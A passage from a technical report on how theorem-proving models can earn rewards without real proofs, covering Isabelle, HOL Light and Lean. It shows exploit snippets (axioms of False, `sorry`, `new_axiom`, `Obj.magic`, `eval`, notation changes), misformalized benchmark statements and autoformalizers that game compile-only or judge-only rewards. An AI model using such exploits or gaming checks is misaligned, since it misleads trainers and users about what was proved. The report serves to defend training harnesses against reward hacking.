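  by (rule trans [OF only only [symmetric]])
```

The class contains types with only one element. The file claims without proof that the natural numbers are such a type, and 2 = 5 follows. Isabelle used to lose the tag marking the unproved claim at the `instance` line, so the theorem could appear not to depend on it. Makarius's repair made the kernel track these steps too, but also made Isabelle 2% to 10% slower. He wrote that, after two decades, Isabelle's developers could "officially claim that oracles are tracked by the inference kernel".

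Declared axioms are a bigger gap, and `thm_oracles` still doesn't cover them:

```isabelle
axiomatization where cheat: "False"

theorem two_eq_five: "(2::nat) = 5"
  using cheat by (rule FalseE)
```

wenzelm (2019), in *more documentation on oracles*, describes an oracle as a function that "produces axioms on the fly". Logically, then, the two are the same, but the kernel tags only oracles. For this theorem `thm_oracles` would list nothing, whereas Lean's `#print axioms` would list `cheat`. A harness has to inspect the theory's axioms separately, and Isabelle makes this awkward by storing ordinary definitions as axioms too. It is easier to forbid new axioms in the submission altogether.

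Meituan's prover made every number divide every other in Lean by registering a false instance. That trick doesn't carry over directly to Isabelle, where a type can belong to a class in only one way. A policy with control of the file could still withdraw the notation for divisibility and attach the same symbol to its own definition. The harness would then need to compare the theorem's internal form with the official one, as in Lean.

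### What Isabelle proves and what it takes on trust

Isabelle users depend heavily on Sledgehammer, a tool that sends a goal to external automatic provers. They usually don't have to trust those provers. Paulson and colleagues explain that Sledgehammer takes from the external prover only the list of library theorems it used, typically no more than eight. One of Isabelle's own tactics then proves the goal again from those theorems, through the kernel. Blanchette, Böhme and colleagues, in *Semi-intelligible Isar Proofs from Machine-Generated Proofs*, call this reconstruction a safeguard against bugs. If an external prover wrongly reports success, the reconstruction fails.

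Sledgehammer can nevertheless make an existing hole easier to exploit. In a mailing-list thread with Lammich, Lawrence Paulson remarked that Sledgehammer is good at finding contradictions when people have used `sorry` too freely. If a training environment contains a false lemma left unproved with `sorry`, a policy can call Sledgehammer on any goal, and the tool may find a contradiction that the policy hasn't noticed.

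Oracles, by contrast, return results that Isabelle never derives. An early version of the manual text, *tuned section "Oracles"* (wenzelm, 2008), made users responsible for judging whether an external reasoner was trustworthy. The HOL4 documentation page *mk_oracle_thm* describes the same arrangement. A tool can inject any statement as a theorem, and a tag then follows every result derived from it.

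The oracle that matters most for training is probably `eval`. Like Lean's `native_decide`, it compiles a claim, runs the program and accepts the answer. wenzelm (2016), in *Evaluation*, compares it with two slower methods:

| Method | How it evaluates | What one has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| `code_simp` | Rewrites the term step by step through the kernel | Little beyond the kernel |
| `normalization` | Runs a program that can also handle some unknowns | A considerable amount of extra code |
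| `eval` | Runs compiled ML code | The code generator, its settings and the ML system |

Paulson (2025), in *Computing huge Fibonacci numbers, by proof and by code*, calls the translation to code "obviously correct" (his quotation marks), but notes that nobody has verified it and that "purists prefer to avoid it". Paulson and colleagues describe a verified alternative, a code generator by Hupel that targets CakeML, a dialect of ML with a verified compiler.

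Users can tell the standard code generator how to translate a constant, and an incorrect translation makes it easy to prove `False`. A policy confined to the proof body can't change those settings. It could still exploit an existing fault, and one user running generated code found a bug in the big-integer arithmetic of Isabelle's ML system.

Trainers can't simply replace `eval` with `code_simp`, which is often several orders of magnitude slower, according to Eberl (2020) in *A suggestion*. But they can see which proofs used `eval`, because `thm_oracles` lists the evaluation oracle.

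Isabelle files can also contain ML programs. Makarius's test file uses one to change how much the kernel records mid-session. The protected type still prevents ordinary ML code from creating a theorem without proving it, but a program could alter files or print a false success message. Rerunning the file would also rerun the program. For most training problems, the simplest solution is to forbid embedded ML.

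| Exploit in Isabelle | Would `thm_oracles` reveal it? | Another defence |
|---|---|---|
| `sorry` | Yes | Batch build with `quick_and_dirty` locked off |
| `sorry` in a type-class instance | Yes, since 2019 | The same |
| Declared axiom of `False` | No | Forbid new axioms |
| False result from `eval` | Yes | Recheck with `code_simp` where feasible |
| Changed notation | No | Compare the theorem's internal form |
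| ML program that attacks the harness | No | Forbid embedded ML and use a sandbox |

### A contradiction from definitions alone

Isabelle has also allowed users to derive a contradiction without an oracle, added axiom or ML program, by combining two features that are harmless separately. The first lets users declare a constant before defining it and overload it with different definitions at different types. The second lets them define a new type from a nonempty set of existing values.

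Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu combined the two in this way, shown in simplified notation:

```text
constant  c : any type
type      T = {True, c}
define    c at type bool  :=  not all elements of T are equal
```

If `c` is true, then `T` contains only `True`, so all its elements are equal and `c` is false by definition. If `c` is false, then `T` contains both truth values, so its elements are not all equal and `c` is true by definition. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so `False` follows.

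The underlying problem is that the type and the constant depend on each other. Developers had been looking for such circular dependencies for years. Paulson and colleagues recount that Wenzel worked out conditions for safe overloading in 1997 but left out definitions interleaved with new types. In 2006 Steven Obua found that Isabelle accepted overloaded definitions that led to contradictions, and he built a checker outside the kernel to detect them. Wenzel and Florian Haftmann then put a simpler, stricter check inside the kernel, but it still accepted circular dependencies that combined overloading with type definitions.

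Kunčar and Popescu repaired it by tracking dependencies through constants and types together. In the example, the extended check follows the chain from `T` to `c` and back to `T`, and rejects the definition. They also proved that definitions passing the new check keep the logic consistent.

*Mechanisation of Model-theoretic Conservative Extension for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2021) reports that that proof contained wrong assumptions, which a later formalization uncovered and corrected. The formalization, *A Mechanised Semantics for HOL with Ad-hoc Overloading* (2020), gives a machine-checked proof that this kind of overloading is consistent.

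In a harness with the old check, `thm_oracles` would not have flagged the resulting theorem. But a policy could have used the contradiction only if it was allowed to write its own definitions, and no policy is known to have used it.

### HOL Light and the language beneath it

HOL Light takes the LCF idea furthest. *FASiM* (2020), a circuit analysis paper that uses HOL Light, puts the system's trusted core at about 400 lines of OCaml. But users also write their proofs as OCaml programs, so a policy that writes ordinary HOL Light scripts can use a general-purpose programming language.

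The simplest exploit is to call `new_axiom`, which the kernel provides on purpose:

```ocaml
let cheat = new_axiom `F`;;
let two_eq_five = CONTR `2 = 5` cheat;;
```

Here `F` is the false proposition, and `CONTR` derives any statement from it. Another function, `mk_thm`, calls `new_axiom` to turn any statement into a theorem. The function `axioms` returns HOL Light's list of all axioms. A fresh session with the standard library has three, so a harness can check for any others. Unlike HOL4's tags, this list doesn't show which theorems depend on an added axiom, so the harness should discard everything proved after that axiom was added.

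OCaml itself has offered ways around the protected type, and *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) describes two. The first is "object magic", an OCaml function that makes the compiler treat a value as having any type, so a program could use it to pass off a made-up value as a `thm`. The second was that programs could change the characters of an existing string. HOL Light stores the names in a theorem as strings, so a program could prove one theorem and then edit it into another. OCaml has since made strings unchangeable by default, but object magic remains. Neither trick would add anything to the list of axioms.

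In 2022, Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell presented Candle, a verified implementation of HOL Light. It addresses these weaknesses by running on CakeML, which has neither loophole, and it builds on earlier work that proved the kernel sound. The CakeML compiler is also verified, so the soundness guarantee extends from the rules of the logic to the machine code.

By Gödel's theorem, HOL can't prove its own consistency, so *Developments in Formal Proofs* notes that verifying HOL inside HOL needs an additional axiom. Even a verified kernel will correctly derive 2 = 5 if `False` is declared as an axiom. Candle strengthens the kernel and the language beneath it, but the harness still has to check the axioms and the statement.

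### How training environments decide that a proof is finished

Most machine-learning work on Isabelle has used PISA (Portal to ISAbelle), which lets a Python program send commands to a running Isabelle session. *Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) explains that Isabelle returns a proof level after each step, which is the nesting depth of the current proof. The level falls to zero when the outermost proof ends.

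Reaching level zero isn't enough to show that a theorem has been proved, because `sorry` and `oops` also end the proof. `oops` abandons the proof and leaves no theorem behind. A harness that checks only the level would reward both. As with DeepSeek's vanished theorems, the remedy is to look up the theorem by name afterwards. Running `thm_oracles` on that name does this and also checks for placeholders.

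Isabelle also checks parts of proofs in parallel, so a theorem can exist before all of its proof has finished. The ML function `Thm.peek_status` shows whether any part is still running or has failed. A harness should wait for those results before giving a reward.

The systems built on PISA use Isabelle's verdict in different ways:

- *Thor* (2022) combines a language model with Sledgehammer, which handles the steps that mainly require finding the right library theorems. Its evaluation used 3,000 theorems from the PISA test set. Because Sledgehammer's proofs go through the kernel, the external provers add little risk.
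- Draft, Sketch, and Prove has a model write an outline from an informal proof, and automatic tools fill the gaps. An outline alone earns nothing if the harness insists on a complete proof.
- Baldur writes whole proofs and uses Isabelle's error messages to repair failed ones. This gives the model the same opportunity to learn what the checker accepts as Lean's messages do.

*Proving Theorems Recursively* deliberately uses `sorry` as a placeholder. Its prover first completes the top level of a proof, leaving `sorry` in place of the deeper parts, and then proves those parts in turn. As with Meituan's sketches, this is sound only if the harness reports success only when no placeholders remain.

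In *ProofAug* (2025), the system tries to fill gaps in the model's proof with Sledgehammer and a fixed set of Isabelle methods that includes `eval`. A finished proof can therefore rest on compiled code even if the model never wrote `eval`, and searching the model's text would miss it. For a competition problem the calculation is probably small and correct, but to exclude `eval`, a harness has to check the final proof or remove `eval` from its own list of methods.

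*A Minimalist Proof Language for Neural Theorem Proving over Isabelle/HOL* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Minilang, a language that limits what a model can write. Minilang has ten core operations and leaves the detailed reasoning to an improved Sledgehammer. It defines a state that a script reaches only when no goals remain. A script that finishes without an error but doesn't reach that state hasn't proved the theorem. For practical reasons, Minilang keeps a few ways to use ordinary Isabelle, which a harness still needs to restrict.

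*HybridProver* (2025) is one of the few Isabelle papers that describe a reward. The model writes 16 proofs for each theorem, and the reward combines the result of Isabelle's check with a penalty of 0.2 for output that contains `sorry` or is malformed. The order of the checks matters much more than the size of the penalty, because it determines whether a proof with `sorry` can also earn the reward for passing. If it can, and every other attempt in the group scores 0, GRPO's rescaling would cancel the penalty, as it can for altered theorems. If it can't, the proof scores below an ordinary failure, so training discourages it.

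*HOList* (Bansal, Loos and colleagues, 2019) introduced a reinforcement learning environment for HOL Light, with theorems from calculus and from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Its prover, DeepHOL, chooses tactics from a fixed list and selects theorems for them to use. It doesn't write OCaml, so it can't call `new_axiom`, `mk_thm` or `Obj.magic`.

A harness for HOL Light can still stop before it has a theorem. In the original LCF design, a tactic returns smaller goals and a function meant to combine their proofs into the theorem. Paulson and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees the function will succeed. A search that stops when no goals remain, without running these functions, has no `thm`. HOList's published code includes a program that turns recorded proofs into OCaml files, and loading those files in HOL Light solves this problem for the proofs that someone rechecks.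 Isabelle avoids the problem by representing an unfinished proof as a theorem with the remaining goals as its hypotheses.

### No documented exploit by a trained policy

There is no public documentation of a trained policy exploiting Isabelle, HOL Light or HOL4. There also seems to be no published case of users finding false successes in PISA or HOList comparable to those in DeepSeek's proofs. Less training on these systems and less checking of the results probably explain this better than greater safety does.

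Many of the Isabelle provers learned mainly by imitation. Xu and colleagues translated about 85% of some 340,000 existing proofs into Minilang and fine-tuned two models on them. Their system proved 79.2% of the PISA benchmark with up to eight attempts per theorem. A model trained this way learns from finished libraries, where `sorry` and false axioms are rare, and gets no reward for finding an exploit. *ProofAug* samples 1,400 attempts per problem in one experiment. That many attempts could turn up a rare exploit, but sampling alone wouldn't train the model to repeat it.

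The exceptions are small or restricted. *HybridProver* adjusted only about 1% of its model's parameters, and DeepHOL could choose only from approved tactics. Meituan's prover, by comparison, was a very large model that could edit most of the file.

Isabelle's slowness has also limited training. *HybridProver* reports that evaluation takes a long time even with few samples, and that several Isabelle servers on one machine compete for resources. *ProofAug* allows Sledgehammer up to 120 seconds per call, so an outline with ten gaps could take 20 minutes. The problem may be easing, because Xu and colleagues have released software for running Isabelle at scale and used it on a cluster of 24 machines with 128 processors each.

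Isabelle has some protection against these exploits. The LCF kernel stops faulty tactics from creating theorems, batch builds reject `sorry` by default, and the rule of one instance per class blocks one of Meituan's exploits. But a policy that can write whole files could still declare `False` as an axiom, which Isabelle's oracle check doesn't report. In a large training run that checked only for errors, such a policy would probably find this exploit, as Meituan's did in Lean.

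## Statements that do not say what was meant

No check on a proof in Lean or Isabelle helps if the official statement is misformalized, meaning that it differs in meaning from the informal problem. Unlike Meituan's prover, the policy then does not have to alter anything, because it only has to prove the statement its trainers gave it.

A correct proof earns an undeserved reward when the formal statement is weaker than the problem. One exercise in ProofNet is to prove that every group with 312 elements has a normal Sylow p-subgroup for some prime p that divides 312. A Sylow p-subgroup is a subgroup whose size is the largest power of p that divides the size of the group. Since 312 = 2³ × 3 × 13, Sylow's theorems require the number of Sylow 13-subgroups to divide 24 and leave remainder 1 when divided by 13. There is therefore only one, so it is normal. Ammanamanchi and colleagues quote a Lean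 version that requires p only to be a natural number, not a prime that divides 312. A policy can pick p = 5, because the Sylow 5-subgroup then contains only the identity element and is normal in any group.

A prover can also earn an undeserved reward from a vacuous statement, whose hypotheses contradict one another, so any conclusion follows. Both faults often come from Lean conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics.

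### Subtraction that stops at zero

A Lean function has to return a value of the right type for every input. Subtracting one natural number from another must therefore give a natural number, and Lean sets 2 − 3 to 0. Suppose an exercise asks for a proof that n² − 10n + 25 is never negative, and the translation uses natural numbers:

```lean
theorem never_negative (n : ℕ) : 0 ≤ n ^ 2 - 10 * n + 25 :=
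  Nat.zero_le _
```

The intended proof rewrites n² − 10n + 25 as (n − 5)², while the Lean proof only cites the fact that no natural number is below zero. The Lean expression can also differ in value from the intended one. At n = 3, the intended value is 4, but Lean evaluates 9 − 30 as 0 and gets 25.

The same convention can make a true claim false. Problem 5164 in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 problems, defines M as the set of numbers a² + 1 and N as the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. The claim is that N contains all of M and more. For b = 1 to 5, the intended values of b² − 4b + 5 are 2, 1, 2, 5 and 10. With natural-number subtraction, they are 5, 5, 5, 5 and 10. N no longer contains 1 or 2, but M still contains 2, so M now contains all of N and more, and nobody can prove the theorem.

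### Division by zero

Lean also gives division by zero a value, which is 0. This is convenient for people who write proofs, because they can state many general facts about fractions without a condition on the denominator. It is dangerous in a claim that something exists:

```lean
theorem has_root : ∃ x : ℝ, (x ^ 5 + x + 1) / (x - 2) = 0 :=
  ⟨2, by norm_num⟩
```

The intended problem requires showing that x⁵ + x + 1 has a real root, for example by noting that it is negative at −1 and positive at 0. The Lean proof instead uses x = 2, where the fraction is 35/0, which Lean evaluates to 0. Adding the hypothesis x ≠ 2 would restore the intended problem.

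Lean defines division by zero as 0, which can make it impossible for the solver to prove a correct answer. The equation (x² − 1)/(x − 1) = 0 has one solution, −1. In Lean, x = 1 is also a solution, so a theorem that lists −1 as the only solution is false.

### A period of zero

A problem from the 2011 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad concerns an infinite repeating word in two letters, a and b. Its shortest period N is greater than 2ⁿ. A finite word U is called ubiquitous if Ua, Ub, aU and bU all appear in the infinite word, and the task is to prove that there are at least n ubiquitous words. An early CombiBench version had these hypotheses:

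```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The third was meant to say that N is the shortest period. It fails at zero:

1. By `hN`, N is greater than 0, so `hW'` applies to N′ = 0.
2. It then states that W does not have period 0.
3. Having period 0 means that W(z + 0) = W(z) for every position z, which is true of any word.
4. The hypotheses contradict each other, and the existence of n ubiquitous words follows.

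In Lean the whole proof fits on one line and never mentions a ubiquitous word:

```lean
exact (hW' 0 (Nat.zero_lt_of_lt hN) (fun z => by simp)).elim
```

CombiBench's developers have since corrected the statement. It is enough to require that N′ be greater than 0.

*CombiBench* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that six graduate students wrote its statements by hand. All had more than a year's experience with Lean, and they included a major contributor to Mathlib and a Mathlib reviewer. Almost every Olympiad-level problem took the team over three hours, and some took more than eight.

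A problem in FormalMATH has a similar fault. The task is to prove that n divides a_n for a sequence in which, for every positive n, the sum of a_d over all divisors d of n is 2^n. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version also includes n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 as empty, so at n = 0 the hypothesis equates an empty sum with 2^0. This reduces to 0 = 1, which makes the theorem vacuous.

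### What the 2026 audit counted

In an audit published at ICML 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues used automated checkers to search 13 released variants of five benchmarks for such faults. The checkers look for risky patterns in a statement after elaboration. For example, when a checker finds a division by b, it tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and warns if it fails. Other checkers try to derive `False` from the hypotheses, or test small values in search of a counterexample.

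The checkers issued 4,833 warnings. The researchers count 398 of these as certified, meaning that Lean can confirm the fault. The table shows some of the variants.

| Benchmark variant | Problems | Warnings | Certified faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMATH, full set | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet#, a corrected version | 371 | 67 | 1 |
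| miniF2F, an early Lean 4 port | 488 | 79 | 13 |
| miniF2F, Harmonic's corrected version | 485 | 74 | 0 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| All 13 variants | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

ProverBench has more warnings than problems, so the warning count is not an error rate. One statement can set off several checkers, and problems that appear in several forks or subsets are counted each time. Many warnings are also false alarms. When the researchers labeled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand, 13 concerned expressions that had a suitable condition the checker failed to recognize. Even a missing condition may be harmless, if the theorem also holds in the case that the condition would have excluded.

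Half of the 398 certified faults are the 199 axioms in ProverBench. Some of these axioms are true, so they don't show that 199 statements are false or vacuous. The counterexample checker sometimes uses `native_decide`, so a few certificates may depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. The certified count also misses statements that are true but too weak, such as the Lean version of the group theory exercise, which contains nothing false or contradictory.

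People can misjudge a statement too. One of the audit's main examples is a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T from a vector space V. It asks for a subspace U of V that meets the null space of T only at zero and that T maps onto its whole range. The Lean version omits the condition that V is finite-dimensional. The statement is true without that condition, although the researchers call it essential. Lean's ordinary axioms imply that every subspace of any vector space has a complement, and a complement of the null space is the U required. The Lean version is more general than the exercise, but no easier.

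### Corrections that raise scores and corrections that lower them

To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 problems from four datasets, each with a certified fault, and ran two provers on the original and corrected versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2.

The provers scored zero on the original 20 statements because those statements were unprovable, but they could prove some of the corrected versions. Including the faulty versions in a benchmark therefore makes a prover look worse than it is.

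Some statements in ProofNet were weaker than the exercises they formalized, and repairing them lowered the pass rates of the provers that the researchers tested. The researchers give no figures for the drop. Errors that raise scores can partly cancel errors that lower them, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that a benchmark is sound.

An unprovable statement usually just wastes computing time in training, because the model learns nothing from GRPO when every attempt fails. But if the harness has another flaw, such as an unguarded axiom, only attempts that exploit it can earn rewards on that statement.

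### Filtering machine-translated statements

Most training teams could not write hundreds of thousands of statements by hand at CombiBench's pace, so they use an autoformalizer, a model that translates informal mathematics into formal statements. They then try to filter out the bad translations.

Compilation is the first filter. It removes statements that Lean can't process, but it shows very little about whether the rest mean what was intended. *SHADOWBENCH* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on translating 178 postgraduate and research-level theorems, together with their proofs, into Lean. The best system, Claude Code running Opus 4.8 with a set of Lean tools, produced code that compiled for 61.8% of the theorems. Only 11.2% of the theorems had the intended statement, which is fewer than one in five of those that compiled. Typical training problems are much easier, so these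 figures don't estimate the error rate in an olympiad collection.

The researchers checked whether a translation kept the intended meaning by using shadow theorems, which are smaller theorems that together are equivalent to the intended one. A translation passes if Lean can derive each shadow from it and can derive it from all the shadows combined. Any two theorems that have proofs logically imply each other, so the derivations must be simple to be evidence of matching meaning. A single `exact` is enough for 77% of the derivations. The verdicts agreed with those of experts 98.8% of the time, compared with 80.6% for BEq+, an earlier method that tries to prove equivalence to one reference translation, and 17.8% for compilation alone. Someone must first write a correct reference statement for each theorem, so the method is suited to testing an autoformalizer, not to filtering a new corpus.

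Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FormalMATH*, report what happened at each stage when they filtered translations without references. FormalMATH is a benchmark, but a team building a training set can use the same automatic stages:

1. Of all the translations, 92.4% compiled.
2. Several general-purpose models translated each Lean statement back into ordinary language and compared the result with the original problem. About 32% of the translations won the approval of every model.
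3. A prover tried to prove the negation of each remaining statement. This removed another 1.6%, leaving 30.1%.
4. Twelve experts with the skills of Olympiad medalists read the rest and kept 21.7%.

The experts rejected about 28% of the statements that had passed every automatic filter. A training set made with only the first three stages would have contained all of them. The experts' work cost $6.89 per statement, so checking a million statements this way would cost nearly $7 million. The later audit still found certified faults in the published benchmark, equal in number to about 2.5% of its problems and including 55 counterexamples.

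Proving the negation can expose a false statement but not a vacuous one, which is true. To detect contradictory hypotheses, a trainer has to keep them and replace the conclusion with `False`. Here is a version of an example from the audit:

```lean
theorem broken (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : x = 7 := by
  sorry

-- the test for contradictory hypotheses
example (x : ℤ) (h₁ : x < 0) (h₂ : x > 0) : False := by
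  omega
```

The tactic `omega`, which solves linear integer arithmetic problems, succeeds, so `broken` is vacuous. The negation test has to negate the entire theorem, including "for every x". If a pipeline negated only the conclusion, it would test whether the theorem fails for every x, and would miss a theorem that fails for only one value.

| Fault | Compilation | Proving `False` from the hypotheses | Proving the negation | Model judges |
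|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | missed | caught if the prover finds the contradiction | missed | sometimes caught |
| False statement | missed | missed | caught if the prover finds a counterexample | sometimes caught |
| True but weaker than the problem | missed | missed | missed | sometimes caught |

Both logical tests are limited by the ability of the prover that runs them. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) reports that existing provers do poorly at formal proofs by counterexample. The small share of statements that Yu and colleagues removed by negation may therefore reflect a weak prover as much as a lack of false statements.

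Only the judges can detect that a statement is too weak, and they do so with mixed results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues gave models 92 problems with known labels and asked about six types of error in each. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning, detected 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real. GPT-5.2 detected 91%, and 24% of its reports were correct. For a trainer with plenty of statements, false alarms matter less than missed errors, because each false alarm only removes a good statement. The models did worst on mistranslated logic, the type that includes contradictory hypotheses. On a scale that combines detection with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the best score for that type was 0.18, compared with 0.57 for wrong definitions. Judges are therefore poorly suited to finding vacuous statements, which gives trainers more reason to run the logical test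 as well.

### What a policy learns from a vacuous statement

When a statement is vacuous, meaning its hypotheses contradict each other, the harness rewards any attempt that derives the contradiction. GRPO then makes such attempts more likely on other statements. Deriving a contradiction from assumptions is a legitimate method that mathematicians often use, and the search for one fails when the hypotheses are consistent. Unlike declaring an axiom, it cannot lead to a false theorem.

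A model that solves the problem about ubiquitous words at N′ = 0 gets no practice in reasoning about words. If it makes a habit of exploiting faulty statements, it could also mislead a later user who writes one and receives a valid proof without any warning that the hypotheses contradict each other.

Several training teams filter statements by pass rate. This removes most false statements, because they normally have no accepted proofs, and statements with obvious contradictions, because nearly every attempt finds them. If the policy finds a contradiction only occasionally, the statement stays in the set.

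Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a proof, labeled as model-generated, that uses the period-0 contradiction. It derives `False` as shown earlier and concludes the theorem from it. A comment in the proof explains the contradiction. As printed, one line cites a lemma that 2ⁿ is at least 1 to prove that 2ⁿ is at least 2. Lean should reject that line, though it is easy to repair. The example shows how a model can use a vacuous statement, but the researchers do not name the model or describe its training, so the example does not show that reinforcement learning taught the model to look for one.

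Yu and colleagues observed that the provers they tested often replaced several steps of reasoning with one call to a powerful tactic such as `aesop`. The provers may have learned this from vacuous statements, since such tactics can search the hypotheses for a contradiction automatically and a policy could be rewarded for calling them without identifying the flaw itself. But a policy would also learn to call these tactics from easy, sound problems, so the observation isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

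A trainer could directly measure whether training makes the policy better at finding contradictions. For each accepted proof, the trainer would replace the theorem's conclusion with `False` and ask a prover to adapt the proof. If the adapted proof passes, the statement is vacuous. The trainer would count these cases at successive checkpoints, on a fixed set of statements that includes some deliberately contradictory ones.

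### Erdős Problem 124

In November 2025, Harmonic's prover Aristotle solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that appeared to have been open for nearly 30 years. The formal statement was easier than the conjecture Erdős and his coauthors originally published.

The problem starts with several whole numbers chosen as bases, each at least 3, such that the fractions 1/(d − 1), taken over all the bases d, add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer is a sum of powers of the chosen bases, using each power of each base at most once.

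The easier version allows the power d⁰ = 1. The answer then follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Write all the available powers in increasing order, starting with 1. If each entry is at most 1 more than the sum of the entries before it, then every positive integer is a sum of entries from the list. To check this for an entry x, take one base d and let dᵐ be its first power that is not below x. The smaller powers of d add up to

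$$1 + d + \dots + d^{m-1} = \frac{d^m - 1}{d - 1} \ge \frac{x - 1}{d - 1}.$$

Adding this up over all the bases gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So x is at most 1 more than the sum of the smaller entries, as the criterion requires.

The harder version excludes the 1s and requires that the bases have no common factor. Without the 1s, each base's sum is smaller by 1, and the argument no longer works.

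In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked on the Lean forum whether Aristotle's proof was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was correct. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, confirmed the same day that Aristotle had correctly proved a problem that Erdős posed in at least one source. This was the easier of two versions, and Erdős had asked it in two fairly obscure collections in 1997. The harder version came from a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, and Aristotle's proof seemed to have no bearing on it. Bloom thought the easier version was about as hard as a competition problem and doubted that many people had seriously tried to solve it.

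Mathematicians described the statement in ways that seem to conflict. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Boris Alexeev of Harmonic, who ran the prover, as believing that the statement faithfully formalizes "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on the website. It also quotes Terence Tao calling the statement a "weaker version" that arose because Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Alexeev was comparing it with the website's question, and Tao with the 1996 conjecture. The proof covers every positive integer, which is more than the website's question required, but it falls short of the 1996 conjecture.

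Ammanamanchi and colleagues call the case a misformalization that went unnoticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. Bloom's account suggests a different explanation. The Lean statement matched something Erdős had written, and Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the problem, but called this speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, which is weak evidence that its authors had overlooked it. If the error was in the source, comparing the Lean statement with the source could not have revealed it.

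Aristotle proved the theorem that Alexeev gave it, and nobody involved reported that it had learned to seek out weak statements. In a training run, though, that proof would have earned the same reward as a proof of the harder conjecture, and either would have counted as a solved problem. Mathematicians did distinguish between the two. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) describes #728, a later problem, as the first in the collection that people regard as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system.

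Bloom had already done much to prevent such confusion by working out the most sensible version of problems that Erdős had stated unclearly (Quanta Magazine, 2026). On another problem, number 367, Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean formalization but wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

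Provers can also help find these faults. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention that work with Aristotle exposed a missing hypothesis in the formal version of Problem 56 and a condition on the wrong variable in Problem 480. In Nguyễn's thread, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on an entire public collection of formalized conjectures and reporting every misformalized statement they exposed, along with the successes and failures. A training team could check its own statements similarly by having someone read the shortest accepted proofs of the problems it had expected to be hardest.

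## Rewarding a model for statements that can be proved

A policy that proves a misformalized statement benefits from someone else's mistake. A training team may also reward the model that writes the statements, which may be an autoformalizer or a conjecturer (a model that invents theorems for a prover to practice on). If that model is rewarded whenever its statement compiles or has a proof, training pushes it towards empty, easy and contradictory statements. Stricter proof checking doesn't help, because every proof can be sound.

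### Three rewards for an autoformalizer

Trainers can pay an autoformalizer when its statement compiles, when a prover proves it, or when a judge, usually another language model, calls it faithful to the problem. A model can earn each of these rewards without translating anything:

| Reward | Degenerate output that earns it |
|---|---|
| The statement compiles | `theorem t : False := sorry` |
| A prover proves the statement | `theorem t : True`, or any conclusion after contradictory hypotheses |
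| A judge calls the statement faithful | The original problem, copied out in English |

In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) saw two of these outputs while training an autoformalizer with GRPO. They normally rewarded it only if a statement compiled and satisfied a judge. In each of two further runs, they removed one of the checks and tested the resulting model on ProofNet.

When rewarded for compilation alone, the model soon gave nearly the same irrelevant answer to every problem. For an exercise about complex functions, it wrote `theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry`. All its statements compiled, but the judge found none of them faithful. When rewarded for the judge's approval alone, the model copied the wording of the problem into its answer. The judge approved 74.66% of the answers, but only one of the 371 for ProofNet (0.27%) compiled. Training with both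 checks raised the share of ProofNet problems that a 7-billion-parameter model translated acceptably from 4.04% to 26.15%.

Even the combined reward can produce a vacuous statement. Huang and colleagues print a typical output for an exercise about a function f that is holomorphic (differentiable in the complex sense) on an open set. The exercise is to show that f is constant if its imaginary part is. The first hypothesis of the translation begins:

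```lean
∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧ ...
```

This requires every set of complex numbers to be open. A single point is not an open set, so the hypothesis is false and any conclusion follows from it. The second hypothesis should make the imaginary part constant, but it requires only that equal values of f have equal imaginary parts, which is true of every function. Huang and colleagues don't report whether this statement passed both checks.

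Huang and colleagues compared the judge with human reviewers. For the model trained with this reward, the judge approved 50.4% of the statements that compiled and the reviewers approved 38.8%, so at least 23% of the judge's approvals were wrong. For an older autoformalizer trained without the reward, the figures were 37.4% and 25.0%. Because the gap was about 12 percentage points for both models, they conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking. The reviewers' figures suggest a real improvement, but with about 100 samples per model, the comparison could miss a modest amount of hacking.

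Another comparison by Huang and colleagues shows why the judge used to train a model shouldn't also score it. They trained one autoformalizer with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge and another with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then scored both with the smaller judge. With one attempt per problem, the model trained with the smaller judge scored higher, 11.7% to 9.6%. The difference may reflect better translations or outputs tailored to that judge.

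### Adding provability to the reward

*ReForm* (2025) rewards a model for meeting the same two conditions as FormaRL, and also for accurately criticizing its own drafts. Neither method requires the statement to have a proof. Such a requirement can give a bad translation a higher reward than a good one, even if it is meant to remove false translations.

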